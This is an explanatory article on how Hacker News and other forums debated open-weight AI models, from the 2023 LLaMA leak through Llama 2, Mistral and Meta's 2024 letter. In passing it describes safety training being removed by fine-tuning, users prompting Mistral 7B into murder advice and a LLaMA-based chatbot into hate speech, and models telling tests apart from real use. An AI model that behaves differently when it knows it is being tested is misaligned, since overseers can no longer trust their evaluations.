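# Hacker News and open-weight AI models, from the LLaMA leak to 2026

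## Hacker News, model weights and the choice to release them

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone may download and run on their own hardware. Some companies release their models this way, while others keep them on their own computers and sell access. A company cannot recall a model once strangers have copied it, and some of them may use it to do harm, but people who have a copy do not depend on the company. Since Meta's language model LLaMA leaked online in March 2023, developers have had much of their debate about this choice on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers.

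### How Hacker News works

Paul Graham, a programmer and investor, started Hacker News in February 2007 as a project of Y Combinator, a firm that funds young technology companies and still owns and pays for the site. According to the Hacker News FAQ, the site's team is "editorially independent" and moderates less when a story concerns Y Combinator or a company it has funded. Y Combinator does get some privileges, such as front-page space for its companies' job ads and launches. The ownership matters here because Y Combinator signed a letter in the 2026 dispute over restricting open-weight models, and outsiders have little means of checking the site's claim of independence.

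Two people moderate Hacker News publicly. Daniel Gackle, who writes as "dang", did so alone for several years and introduced Tom Howard as the second public moderator in *Tell HN: Announcing tomhow as a public moderator* (April 2025).

Users submit links, which the site calls stories, and discuss each one in a thread beneath it. Any user can vote a story up, and a story's points are its score from these votes. Users can't vote stories down, so a reader who dislikes one can only comment, ignore it or flag it as breaking the rules. Users who have collected enough votes on their own posts can, however, vote down other people's comments, and the text of a downvoted comment fades.

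The front page ranks stories by both points and age, favoring newer ones. Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, gave the formula then in use as (votes − 1)^0.8 ÷ (age in hours + 2)^1.8, multiplied by a penalty factor whose details the site keeps private. Penalties aside, an hour-old story with 11 votes would rank above a ten-hour-old story with 101. User flags, moderators' decisions and software that demotes overheated discussions also affect the ranking, so a story on a contentious subject like AI can drop because people are arguing about it in the comments.

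Luck also affects how many points a story gets. Stoddard recorded the rankings every ten minutes for about two weeks in 2014 and picked out stories that had entered them with exactly three votes, within half an hour of submission. These stories were close to equal at that moment, but some landed on the first page and others on the second, depending on what else people had posted. Those that landed on the first page ended with a median of 35 points, compared with 5 for those on the second, because few users look at page two.

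Stoddard then estimated how many votes each story would have drawn if equal numbers of people had seen it without knowing its score. Actual scores followed this estimate more closely than earlier experiments had suggested they would. A high score is therefore decent evidence that a story appealed to many readers, but a low score is much weaker evidence that it didn't, since few people may have seen the story.

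### What the threads can and cannot show

Upvoting a story on Hacker News doesn't necessarily mean agreeing with it. The site's guidelines tell users to vote for what they "personally find interesting", so a story about a proposed ban on open-weight models could collect a thousand points from people who strongly oppose it. The points also don't show how many readers saw the story and didn't vote for it.

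It is also hard to say who the readers are. In 2020 dang put the audience at roughly five million a month, but said the site avoids tracking people closely enough to count them well. By the moderators' own figures, most users are outside Silicon Valley, though many outsiders take the comments to represent it. In 2018 dang placed 5% to 14% of users in Silicon Valley, 32% to 56% in the United States as a whole and 28% to 35% in Europe. The ranges are wide because they depend on how one defines a user and measures location. More recent evidence is thin. In *Ask HN: What is the international distribution/statistics of HN visitors?* (December 2025), one blogger reported that 51% of the traffic arriving from Hacker News was American, and warned that ad blockers hide many visitors from such counts.

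Commenters come from many countries, which affects how one should read an argument about, say, American regulation. In 2020, dang argued that readers tend to assume a commenter comes from their own country, and so mistake an ordinary opinion from elsewhere for an extreme one from nearby.

No representative poll of Hacker News members exists. Users can post polls on the site, but these only count people who see them and choose to answer. Researchers have also had trouble reaching members. Aniche, Treude and colleagues (2018), in *How Modern News Aggregators Help Development Communities Shape and Share Knowledge*, recruited their interviewees from Reddit, a larger discussion site, because Hacker News had no way to contact its contributors. When they later shared a survey on five sites, including Hacker News, only 21 of the 99 responses came from Hacker News.

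Hacker News commenters select themselves, and some have a stake in whether model weights are released. *Social Media Reactions to Open Source Promotions* (Meakpaiboonwattana, Tarntong and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,195 stories, posted between May 2022 and May 2024, that linked to AI projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. At least 19% of AI developers had promoted their own projects on Hacker News. People whose products run on free models have a reason to want free models, which doesn't make their arguments wrong but does affect how often those arguments appear.

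Attempts to measure the general mood have not produced a clear answer, and neither of the two described here measured opinions about releasing weights. Meakpaiboonwattana and colleagues used a language model to sort the stories and 4,476 direct replies into positive, negative and neutral. Most were neutral, and more were positive than negative. In *65% of Hacker News Posts Have Negative Sentiment, and They Outperform*, the blogger Philipp Dubach classed nearly two thirds of 32,000 posts on all subjects as negative. The negative posts averaged 35.6 points, against 28 for posts overall. Dubach acknowledged that the classifier might be badly calibrated. The samples also differed, and people showing their AI projects will naturally draw kinder replies than posts in general.

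The order in which people comment adds further distortion. Quick objections to an article often come first. Other readers see these and defend the article, often at more length and with more care, and their later comments tend to get more votes. The top comment may therefore be a reaction to earlier comments. Threads close to new comments after two weeks, so they record only early reactions, and nobody can return a year later to admit a mistake.

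Partisans on both sides are also convinced that the site is against them. In June 2026 dang described it as "a statistical cloud" from which readers pick out the comments that annoy them most, and agreed that people feel more strongly about AI than about most technical subjects. Anyone who quotes a few comments to show what "Hacker News thinks" can make the same mistake.

Still, the threads are useful for some purposes. They preserve arguments in people's own words from the time, with the replies directly underneath. Someone who reads many threads over several years can see which arguments keep returning, which ones readers vote to the top, and which objections never get a good answer. Commenters who run the models themselves often add practical detail that company announcements leave out. A newer complication is that AI can also write comments. The site's guidelines now forbid this, and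 the thread about that rule, *Don't post generated/AI-edited comments. HN is for conversation between humans* (March 2026), drew 4,102 points and 1,582 comments. The rule cannot guarantee that a human wrote every later comment.

### Weights, and who controls a copy

A language model continues a piece of text. It turns the text into numbers and combines these with a very large set of stored numbers, called weights, through repeated multiplication and addition. This gives the probability that each word, or fragment of a word, comes next. The model picks one of these words or fragments, adds it to the text and starts again. The weights begin as random values, and training gradually adjusts them until the model predicts its training text well.

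Training a model can cost many millions of dollars, but the result is a file. OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion weights. At four bytes each, they take up about six gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The code needed to run a model is short by comparison and usually public. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without an internet connection or further contact with its developer.

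Users of a closed model never receive this file. They reach the model through its owner's app or programming interface (which lets other software send requests), and every request passes through computers that the owner controls. The owner can look for signs of fraud or hacking, shut an account, or withdraw the model entirely. It can also improve the safeguards, meaning the training and filters meant to make a model refuse harmful requests, and every user gets the new version whether they want it or not.

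Once people download a model, its owner can do none of this. It cannot see what people ask, and it has no accounts to close. If it publishes a safer version, users can keep the old one. A license may forbid certain uses, but the owner must find out who is breaking it before enforcing it. Websites can take the file down, which makes new copies harder to find but does not affect existing ones.

Safeguards are also less effective once the weights are released. A company's filters run on its own computers, so they do not come with the weights. The company can train refusals into the weights themselves, but users can weaken or remove these through fine-tuning, which is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. This takes far less computing power than building a model from scratch. Fine-tuning is also one of the main reasons people want weights, because it lets a hospital or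 a small company adapt a model to its own work. A developer that releases weights cannot allow these harmless uses of fine-tuning while preventing harmful ones.

Closed models can also cause harm, since users talk them into answering requests they should refuse and thieves can steal their weights. But their owners can do more about it. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cite security analyses in which AI companies find criminals and state-linked groups using AI for cyberattacks. A company can study users this way when their requests pass through its systems. Bengio and colleagues also warn that tests before release have become less reliable, partly because models more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. An owner who discovers one after release can quickly restrict a closed model, but can do little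 more than warn people about a model they have already downloaded.

Users of a closed model depend on its owner, who can raise prices, change how the model behaves or retire it, and who receives the text users send. Someone who runs a downloaded model can keep private documents on their own machine and use the same version for years.

### Open weights and open source

People often call any downloadable model "open source", and developers have argued over the term since at least 2023. In ordinary software, source code is the text that programmers write and edit, and an open-source license lets anyone use, study, change and share it. On a strict reading, open-source AI has to offer the same freedoms and provide what people need to exercise them. Weights alone may not be enough, because users can run and fine-tune the model but cannot tell from the weights what text it was trained on or how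 to rebuild it.

The narrower term "open-weight" means only that anyone may download the weights, even if the license bans some uses and the training data stays secret. Whether people can download the weights is the distinction that matters for misuse, since a fraudster needs a working model and has no use for a list of its training data.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm that releasing an open-weight model adds to what closed models and existing tools already make possible. People could misuse an open-weight model, but they could also misuse a closed model or a search engine, so the possibility of misuse doesn't show how much harm a release would cause.

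If a closed model will write a convincing fake bank letter for a swindler who presents it as ordinary business correspondence, a downloadable model gives the swindler almost no extra help with that one letter. It might help more with a campaign of a million letters, because no company is watching for the pattern and there is no account to close.

The idea is sensible, but the quantity is hard to measure because it requires a comparison with a world in which the release never happened. Bengio and colleagues find that the use of AI for scams and blackmail is well documented, but that there is little systematic data on how often it happens or how severe it is. The baseline also changes with each release. If each new model is allowed to be slightly more dangerous than the last one released, the small increases could add up to a large one without any single release looking reckless.

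### The GPT-2 precedent

OpenAI faced a version of this problem in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2. The model could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent prose, which was new at the time. OpenAI published a much smaller version and held back the largest, saying that people might use it to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others or automate spam. Many researchers objected that they could not check the company's claims without the model, and some saw the warning as publicity.

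OpenAI called its plan a staged release. It published a larger version in May and another in August, watching for misuse in between. Also in August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University released their own copy of the full-size model, trained with about $50,000 of computing. By then, others could make the model OpenAI was withholding. OpenAI released the largest GPT-2 in November 2019 and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

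When developers argued about LLaMA in 2023, some cited GPT-2 as proof that companies exaggerate the danger of their models. OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-2 does show that a warning can prove premature and that a capable outsider may undo a decision to withhold a model. But GPT-2's harmless record is weaker evidence about later models that can write working software, because GPT-2 lost coherence after a page or so and could not reliably follow instructions. The delay was not necessarily a mistake either, because OpenAI could end it at any time but could not have reversed a release.

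## The LLaMA leak of March 2023

On February 24, 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with roughly 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. It published the code for running them but gave the weights only to researchers, who had to apply through a form and agree not to use the models commercially. Meta said few researchers could study large models because few could afford to train or run one. It reported that the 13-billion-weight model beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on most standard tests.

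Meta does not seem to have been strict about who got a copy of LLaMA's weights. Jack Clark (2023), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter *Import AI* that they were going to seemingly anyone with a university email address. At the end of February he bet $100 that the weights would turn up on a file-sharing network within six months, and they did in about a week.

### How the weights spread

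On March 3, according to The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023), someone posted a torrent of LLaMA on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023) puts the post a day earlier. People who download a torrent pass pieces of the file on to each other, so there is no central server to shut down. Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer who could compare the torrent with Meta's official version, told The Verge that the two matched. Meta would not discuss the leak's origin, but acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process".

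Someone then opened a pull request (a proposal to change a project's files) on Meta's LLaMA page on GitHub and proposed adding the torrent link, as CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* (2023) reported. The joke was that this would save Meta bandwidth. Hacker News users discussed the story in the thread *Facebook LLAMA is being openly distributed via torrents* (March 2023).

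Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts on Hacker News as sillysaurusx, did much to spread the weights. Presser (2023) later published the full text of an interview with The Verge about this. The torrent was going to take more than 16 hours, so Presser looked through the files that had already arrived. One contained the private download link that Meta had issued to the leaker, who had apparently included it by accident. The link still worked and was much faster than the torrent. Presser posted a short script on GitHub that used the link, and announced it on Twitter.

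Meta closed the link within about two hours. Presser, who was at a party, went down to the basement to copy the files to a storage service that did not charge for downloads. Most services do, and thousands of people downloading hundreds of gigabytes each would have cost a lot. Presser recorded the closure at 2:43 a.m. and the new copy at 3:58 a.m. in an early version of the notes for *llama-dl*, so the script was down for a little over an hour.

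### Fitting a model into memory

The script downloaded 235 gigabytes. The four models have about 117 billion weights in total, and Meta stored each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, which comes to about 235 billion bytes.

Downloading the files was easier than running them. A computer needs to hold all of a model's weights in fast memory, and the largest LLaMA takes up 130 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. The A100, then a standard graphics card for AI work, held at most 80 gigabytes. Presser said the model usually needed eight such cards, which few hobbyists could get.

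Quantization shrinks a model by storing each weight in fewer bits. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 values, eight bits 256 and four bits only 16, so using fewer bits rounds the weights more coarsely and makes the model's answers somewhat worse. At eight bits, or one byte, per weight, the largest model takes up 65 gigabytes. The Hacker News user MacsHeadroom reported running it this way on a single 80-gigabyte A100, rented for $1.50 an hour, in a comment that Presser reproduced in a later version of *llama-dl*. A table in a collection of *LocalLLaMA posts*, written by hobbyists who run these models, gives the memory in use as 74 gigabytes. The extra nine gigabytes or so hold the text and intermediate results that the model is working on.

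On March 10, a week after the leak, the Bulgarian developer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program for running LLaMA on a MacBook at four bits per weight. For each group of 32 weights, the program also stored a scale, a number that converts the 16 possible four-bit values back into approximate weights. The scales added about one bit per weight to the size of the files.

| Model | 16 bits per weight | 8 bits | 4 bits plus scales |
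|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 13 GB | 7 GB | 4 GB |
| 13B | 26 GB | 13 GB | 8 GB |
| 33B | 65 GB | 33 GB | 20 GB |
| 65B | 130 GB | 65 GB | 41 GB |

The smaller models could now run on ordinary computers. Justine Tunney (2023), a llama.cpp contributor, wrote in April that a PC with 32 gigabytes of memory could comfortably run the 33-billion-weight version. In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) described running the two smallest models on a laptop within a day of llama.cpp's release. He had expected to wait years for this. By March 13 other people had the smallest model working on a Raspberry Pi, a very cheap computer, at 10 seconds per word or fragment, and on a Pixel phone at 26 seconds.

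Many developers were surprised that a laptop was fast enough to be useful. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy explained why in a post that Willison quoted that August. To produce each fragment of text for a single user, the computer has to read every weight from memory, which takes longer than the calculations. An A100 can calculate about 200 times as fast as an M2 MacBook but can read its memory only about 20 times as fast, so the laptop is roughly 20 times slower at this task. A MacBook that reads 100 gigabytes a second can go through a four-gigabyte model about 25 times a second, so it can produce at most 25 fragments a second, which is faster than most people read.

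Many of the first people to try LLaMA thought it was bad. Presser initially suspected the same, because the 33-billion-weight model seemed unable to identify Captain Picard. But Meta's sample code had poor settings for choosing each next word, so it picked unlikely words too often and did nothing to discourage repetition. Within days of the leak, Presser changed the settings and found the results close to GPT-3's. The outsiders' quick fix counts in favor of release, but the episode also shows that early testers can underestimate a model's abilities, including dangerous ones.

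### The takedown dispute

When Presser first published the script, he doubted that Meta would go after people for using something it advertised as open source. About two weeks later, in a *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) dated March 20, an agent for Meta told GitHub that Presser's page infringed the company's copyright. GitHub applied the notice to 403 pages, consisting of the original and other users' copies. These pages held a script and some notes but not the weights, and the notice did not affect the torrent.

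Meta was using the takedown procedure in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law. A website that promptly removes material after a takedown notice avoids liability for what its users posted. The user can reply with a counter-notice, and the website can then restore the material unless the complainant sues within about two weeks. Presser sent one, arguing that copyright does not cover model weights. According to Plagiarism Today's early 2024 news roundup *3 Count*, GitHub restored the page and Meta appeared to have taken no further legal action.

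The argument against copyright in the weights is that US law protects human creative expression, but a training process calculates the weights, and they are useful for what they do rather than what they express. One could reply that engineers choose the training text and design the model, and a court might find enough creativity in those choices. Meta could also have relied on its license, but a license is hard to enforce against someone who got the files from a torrent and never agreed to it. No court ruled on these questions because Meta did not sue.

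Later rulings about LLaMA have not settled whether Meta owns copyright in the weights either, because they concern whether Meta infringed other people's copyright. In November 2023 a federal judge rejected the idea that the models were themselves adaptations of the plaintiffs' books as "nonsensical", in a ruling that Willison quoted. *Meta copyright AI success in recent legal battles* (Sookman, 2025) covers Meta's win in the same case, *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which the judge held that training on thirteen authors' books was fair use. Some commentators found the takedown hypocritical, since Meta had used other people's copyrighted work without permission to make the model. Presser's position was also odd, because he had compiled Books3, a collection of books that Meta used in training LLaMA.

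### Presser's case and the warnings

Presser spread the weights mainly because he thought individual programmers should be able to experiment with the same tools as professional researchers. He also thought people overstated the danger. Using a language model to do harm "takes talent, dedication, and time", he told The Verge, and people with bad intentions tend to lack these. People had given similar warnings about GPT-2 in 2019, and four years later hardly anyone cared about it. In any case, he wrote, determined people could already get LLaMA from the torrent.

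His argument was much narrower than a claim that every model should be free to download. Critics often asked whether he would want random people experimenting with nuclear weapons in their basements, and he answered, "No, but we're not there yet." He thought AI might become dangerous at some point in the following ten years. Since nobody can recall a released model, his argument depends on someone noticing the danger before the first dangerous model is released.

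Presser's claims are also in some tension with each other. He predicted that within a year or two people would have something as polished as ChatGPT on their own laptops. If so, misuse would take much less talent and time than it did in March 2023. Presser partly saw this. He described how someone might connect a model to a phone line and have it trick elderly people into giving up their bank details all day, every day, while a human scammer can make only one call at a time. He still expected the benefits to outweigh the harms by at least ten to one, and mentioned personal tutors for children as an example, but he gave no calculation for this ratio.

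After the leak, the cybersecurity researcher Jeffrey Ladish tweeted, "Get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts," and called releasing such models "a terrible idea". Willison, who was delighted to have LLaMA on a laptop, also listed romance scams, disinformation and automated radicalization as likely uses, and pointed out that the limited control companies like OpenAI had over their users was now gone.

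Clark was more concerned about control than about any one misuse. He argued that nobody fully knows what a new model can do, so each additional model in circulation is another chance for someone to discover a dangerous ability. He described Meta's approach as part of a "race to the bottom", in which companies gain attention by releasing what their rivals hold back. He thought it was basically "game over" for attempts to control such models once people could run them on laptops. He also said he was not calling the release bad in itself and expected good science to come of it. Clark's company had a commercial interest in the question because it sold access to a closed model, and Presser had a personal interest in having tools to experiment with.

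Chris Meserole, then at the Brookings Institution, told CyberScoop that the leak had left LLaMA "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the general public but available to any malicious person who looked for it. A highly rated comment on Slashdot, another forum for programmers, under *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* (2023), argued by contrast that people who would now skip the approval process would have lied their way through it anyway. That seems right about determined people, given how freely Meta approved applicants, but it is less convincing about casual ones, who might not bother to lie on an application but will click on a link.

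In *The LLaMA is out of the bag* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote that they knew of no documented case of malicious use outside a research study, even though slightly weaker models such as GPT-J had been free to download for years. They did not count students cheating or websites publishing error-filled AI articles as malicious, because those people wanted to save time or make money, not hurt anyone. Such uses don't require open weights either, since ChatGPT cannot refuse every request for an essay.

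Kapoor and Narayanan also doubted that cheap text would help criminals much. A spammer can already send millions of emails for almost nothing, and the hard part is finding the few people who will fall for the scam. Some spammers write implausible messages so that only the most gullible reply. This argument is good for single messages but weaker for conversations, because human scammers screen out skeptics to save time, while running a model costs very little. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves thought that personalized conversation was probably the biggest threat from language models. They took no position on whether companies should release weights, but said people should rethink the risk if reports of malicious use were still conspicuously absent after a few months.

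### What became of the predictions

The test could miss careful criminals, who try not to get caught. Kapoor and Narayanan had anticipated this objection, arguing that so many harmless misuses had come to light that malicious ones probably would have too. But a student who hands in a chatbot's essay is easier to catch than a fraudster who edits the output and has good reason to hide it.

Bengio and colleagues' findings on scams show that documented cases did later emerge. Ladish was therefore right that scammers would use language models, but without systematic data nobody can say with confidence whether "loads" was accurate, or how much of the increase came from open weights. Someone running LLaMA at home leaves no company records to search, so the known cases probably understate the role of downloaded models.

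One early incident shows how hard it is to blame the leak in particular for misuse. *Runaway LLaMA* (2023), from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described a LLaMA-based chatbot nicknamed BasedGPT that users had prompted into producing hate speech. The chatbot's developer said he had obtained the weights legitimately.

Presser's prediction that LLaMA itself would not cause widespread harm has held up, as far as anyone can tell. His forecast about polished chatbots at home was, if anything, too cautious. On March 13, a week after his interview, Stanford researchers released Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions. In the September 2024 Hacker News thread *Forget ChatGPT: why researchers now run small AIs on their laptops* (705 points, 224 comments), one user described a local coding assistant as "free, private, and offline". Clark was right that nobody could take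 LLaMA back, but "game over" went too far as a claim about all models, because a company can still decline to release its next one and the largest models do not fit on a laptop.

### "We have no moat"

On May 4, Patel and Ahmad (2023) published a leaked document by a Google researcher in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. The researcher argued that neither company had a moat, meaning an advantage that competitors can't easily copy, because people working on open models were catching up with far less money. Patel and Ahmad verified that the document was authentic but disagreed with it.

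Much of the researcher's argument rests on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap method of fine-tuning. A model's weights are stored in large grids of numbers. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 contains about 16.8 million numbers, and ordinary fine-tuning may change them all. With LoRA, developers leave the grid unchanged and train two thin ones, for instance 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which together contain about 65,000 numbers, 256 times fewer than the original. Multiplying the two gives a full-sized grid of corrections to add to the original. The researcher put the cost of such an update at around $100 and noted that people could share updates and build on each other's.

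To show how fast the gap was closing, the researcher used a chart from the developers of Vicuna, another LLaMA-based model. They had asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to grade several chatbots' answers. *Leaked Google document* (Willison, 2023) describes the chart as showing the 13-billion-weight LLaMA at 68% of ChatGPT's score, Alpaca at 76% two weeks later, and Vicuna at 92% a week after that, just behind Google's own chatbot, Bard, at 93%. Even the researcher called this way of evaluating models suspect. A reader on the programming news site LWN (2023) asked several of the models the memo had praised to multiply 3, 4 and 5, and Koala answered 3,000. A model can write in ChatGPT's style without matching its abilities, and a grader that judges mostly by style will miss the difference.

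The researcher concluded that Google's control over how people used its models was "a fiction", since anyone whose use Google prohibited could switch to a free model. The researcher therefore recommended that Google publish the weights of some small models and try to lead the open community. The researcher also thought Meta had clearly benefited most so far, because many developers were improving LLaMA for free after it leaked.

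Willison called the memo the most interesting writing about language models in some time. It also reached Hacker News, where users were still arguing in 2026 about whether cheap local models would eliminate OpenAI's competitive advantage. On LWN, the commenter ekj (2023) saw a benefit of open models even for people who never download one, because they could switch to a reasonably good open alternative if Google or OpenAI restricted its chatbot in ways they disliked.

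Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, accepted in an interview that July that the memo was real but disagreed with its conclusions, though he admitted he had not read it in detail (Roth, 2023, *That Google memo about having 'no moat' in AI was real*). He argued that Google's researchers had produced major breakthroughs before and would do so again. This doesn't answer the point about cost, but it bears on a weakness in the memo. Alpaca and Vicuna were cheap because Meta had already paid to train LLaMA, and Vicuna's developers had also trained on conversations with ChatGPT that users had posted online. Volunteers could improve a capable model for a few hundred dollars, but they still needed a company to spend millions on it first and then let the weights out.

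## Llama 2, Mistral and the argument over openness, 2023 to 2025

On July 18, 2023, about four months after the leak, Meta publicly released the weights of its next model, Llama 2. Anyone who accepted the license could download versions with up to 70 billion parameters and use them commercially. Many developers began arguing about whether Meta was entitled to call the model open source.

### The Llama 2 license

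Any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 came out needed a separate license, which Meta could refuse. Meta also prohibited all users from using Llama 2 or its output to improve any other large language model, and banned a list of uses that included fraud and weapons development.

The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, objected within days. Its definition rules out licenses that discriminate against people or groups or forbid particular uses, and Meta's license did both.

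Hacker News users disagreed about how much this mattered. One critic wrote in 2023 that Meta had "subverted open source" by attaching a bad license to a good model. Another cared more about the training ban, which prohibited people from using Llama to improve models outside the Llama family. A reply pointed out that Meta had also given away PyTorch, a toolkit that much of the field uses to build AI, and asked what more anyone could want. Someone else thought Meta was misusing the term "open source" but didn't want to concede that the license was binding, since no court had ruled on whether it applied to people who had never agreed to it. In July 2024 one commenter described the user limit as a clause against Google and Apple that "we can all be relatively okay with".

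That was reasonable for the user limit, but Meta could change the other terms with each release. With Llama 3.1, in July 2024, it began letting people train other models on Llama's output, as long as they put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name. Two months later it withheld the license for its first image-reading Llama models from people and companies based in the European Union, and it did the same with Llama 4 in 2025. This restriction applied even to small European companies that had dismissed the user limit as a clause aimed at Google.

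In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative published a definition of open-source AI. It requires the weights, the code and a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but not the data itself. Because the system doesn't have to be identical, the definition avoids an objection raised earlier on Hacker News. A commenter had called it "absurd" to expect anyone to be able to reproduce a model, because training involves random choices that nobody records, so a second attempt would produce different weights. The training data is also useful for purposes other than rebuilding the model. Someone who suspects that a model was trained on the answers to a test can check the data without owning thousands of graphics cards.

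### Purists and pragmatists on another forum

The closest thing to systematic evidence about this split comes from r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own hardware. For *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), Lee, Howison and colleagues collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025. They used software to group the posts into 56 topics, chose 23 relevant to their research questions, and picked out heavily discussed posts. One researcher then read and labeled this sample and discussed the labels with the rest of the team. The paper gives the sample size as 134 posts in one place and 124 in another.

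The researchers call members who wanted to protect the established meaning of open source "purists". Some purists insisted on everything needed to rebuild a model, including its training data. Others, equally loyal to the term, would call a system open source even if only the code for running it was available. They compared weights to a program's icons or artwork, which traditional open-source licenses don't require to be free. The analogy is not very convincing, since changing a program's icons doesn't stop it from working, while a language model does nothing without weights.

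"Pragmatists" judged a release by what it let them do. One called a language model's source "economically useless" because hardly anyone could afford to retrain the model, but said the weights were immediately useful. Another argued that Meta didn't owe anyone its models and that people should be more grateful.

Members often ran models locally for privacy or to avoid unannounced changes, and one wanted to keep therapy patients' information confidential. Costs varied a lot with the job. One member reported processing eight billion fragments of text for $20 of electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest online provider. Another calculated that a new Apple computer would have to run at full capacity for six years to pay for itself against OpenAI's prices.

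The study covers Reddit, not Hacker News, and a forum for people who run local models will attract people who like them. It also can't show how common each view was. Still, the comments on Llama's license suggest that Hacker News users were divided in a similar way.

### Mistral's bare links

In September 2023 the French company Mistral released Mistral 7B under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license with no user limit and no ban on using the model to train others. Two of LLaMA's creators and a former DeepMind researcher had founded the company earlier that year, and they released the model by posting a torrent link on Twitter. The license was closer to what critics of Meta's license wanted, but people with the strictest definition of openness still had a complaint because Mistral kept its training data secret.

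In December the company posted another bare link, to a model called Mixtral 8x7B. Hacker News users had the files before any documentation existed and worked out the design from a short settings file. Mixtral is a mixture of experts, meaning that many of its weights sit in separate groups called experts. Each layer has eight experts, and a small router picks two for each fragment of text. The model has about 47 billion weights but uses only about 13 billion at a time, so it can run roughly as fast as a 13-billion-weight model. It still needs enough memory for all 47 billion, because the next fragment may need different experts.

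Developers enjoyed the contrast between Mistral's bare link and Google's launch of its Gemini models two days earlier, which included a demonstration video that turned out to be edited. But a bare link gives no account of safety testing. Mistral acknowledged that the chat version of Mistral 7B had no moderation mechanism, and people soon got it to give advice on murder. This showed how few safeguards the model had, though the advice may have been no better than what a search engine would have found.

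In February 2024 Mistral began selling access to its strongest model, Mistral Large, without releasing the weights. Releasing one model under an open license doesn't oblige a company to do the same with the next.

### Zuckerberg's letter

Meta faced more competition when it released Llama 3 in April 2024, and *As Meta debuts its Llama 3 model* (Goldman, 2024) questioned whether the model would keep the company ahead of other open models. On July 23 Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion weights. In published test scores that a Hacker News user copied into a table, that version nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o, with 88.6% against 88.7% on a broad test of knowledge and 73.8% against 76.6% on mathematics.

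Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a letter the same day called "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". He argued that open models would be safer than closed ones and, in a passage that LWN's *Zuckerberg* reproduced, that they would ensure that "power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies". The letter's Hacker News thread, *Open source AI is the path forward* (July 2024), already had 278 comments when someone linked to it from the thread about Llama 3.1.

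In his safety argument, he distinguished accidents from deliberate misuse. He wrote that open models should be less prone to accidents because many outsiders can examine them, as they do with open-source software. For misuse by individuals and small groups, he said the models should be judged against what people could already find quickly through a search engine, a version of the marginal-risk test. He added that if everyone had similar models, governments and large companies could use their greater computing power to keep small bad actors in check.

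The comparison with software only partly works. A programmer who finds a bug in open code can point to the faulty line and publish a repair, but nobody can find a dangerous ability by reading a model's 405 billion weights. Outsiders can still run tests on downloaded weights that a closed model's owner might not allow, and Lee and colleagues cite this as one of the main benefits of open models for safety research.

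Whether Zuckerberg's point about computing power holds depends on the type of harm. A bank can use a large AI system to screen millions of payments for fraud, but a pensioner on the phone with a scammer may have no such system. Extra computing power also helps little once someone has released a disease.

The largest Llama was too big for most home computers. Its weights take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, and about 203 at four bits. One commenter in the thread about Llama 3.1 estimated that a home machine able to run it would cost around $10,000, using ten secondhand graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each. The machine would draw up to 2,800 watts and need two household circuits. These requirements would deter most hobbyists and casual criminals, but not an organized group, and anyone could rent suitable computers.

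### China

Many American critics of open release worried that it would help China. Zuckerberg replied that China would get the models anyway, because its spies were capable and a stolen model could fit on a thumb drive. He thought keeping models closed would mostly deprive universities, small companies and allied countries of them.

Theft takes effort and can fail, though, while publishing a model gives it to everyone at once. Zuckerberg's case is stronger if Chinese companies can build comparable models themselves, and the Llama 3.1 thread already contained some evidence that they could. A commenter posted a programming leaderboard on which DeepSeek Coder V2, an open-weight Chinese model, scored 75.2%, well ahead of the largest Llama 3.1 at 66.2% and slightly ahead of GPT-4o at 72.9%. This was only one test of one skill, but it made it hard to argue that Chinese developers depended on Meta's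 weights.

In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an older, 13-billion-parameter Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta, whose rules banned military use, called this unauthorized but had no way to stop it. Within days Meta announced that American defense agencies could use Llama.

### Meta's motives

Zuckerberg was frank in his letter about Meta's business interests. Meta doesn't depend on selling access to models, and he didn't want the company to rely on another company's AI the way it relied on Apple to reach people's phones.

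In another 2024 discussion, Hacker News users argued over whether Meta deserved any credit. Skeptics said it was commoditizing its complement, which means making the things people use alongside a product cheap so that they use more of the product. Others doubted that a language model was a complement to Facebook at all. One of them wrote that a restaurant benefits from a source of cheap lobster, but not from telling every other restaurant about it. Someone else answered that free models would make content cheaper to produce, and that its producers would then have to compete for advertising space on Meta's sites.

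In the Llama 3.1 thread, one commenter described Meta's strategy as "scorched earth" against OpenAI and argued that Meta could outspend it on computing and staff. A reader who had worked at both companies doubted the point about staff, saying that almost everyone they knew from Meta had asked for a referral to OpenAI and nobody they knew had moved from OpenAI to Meta.

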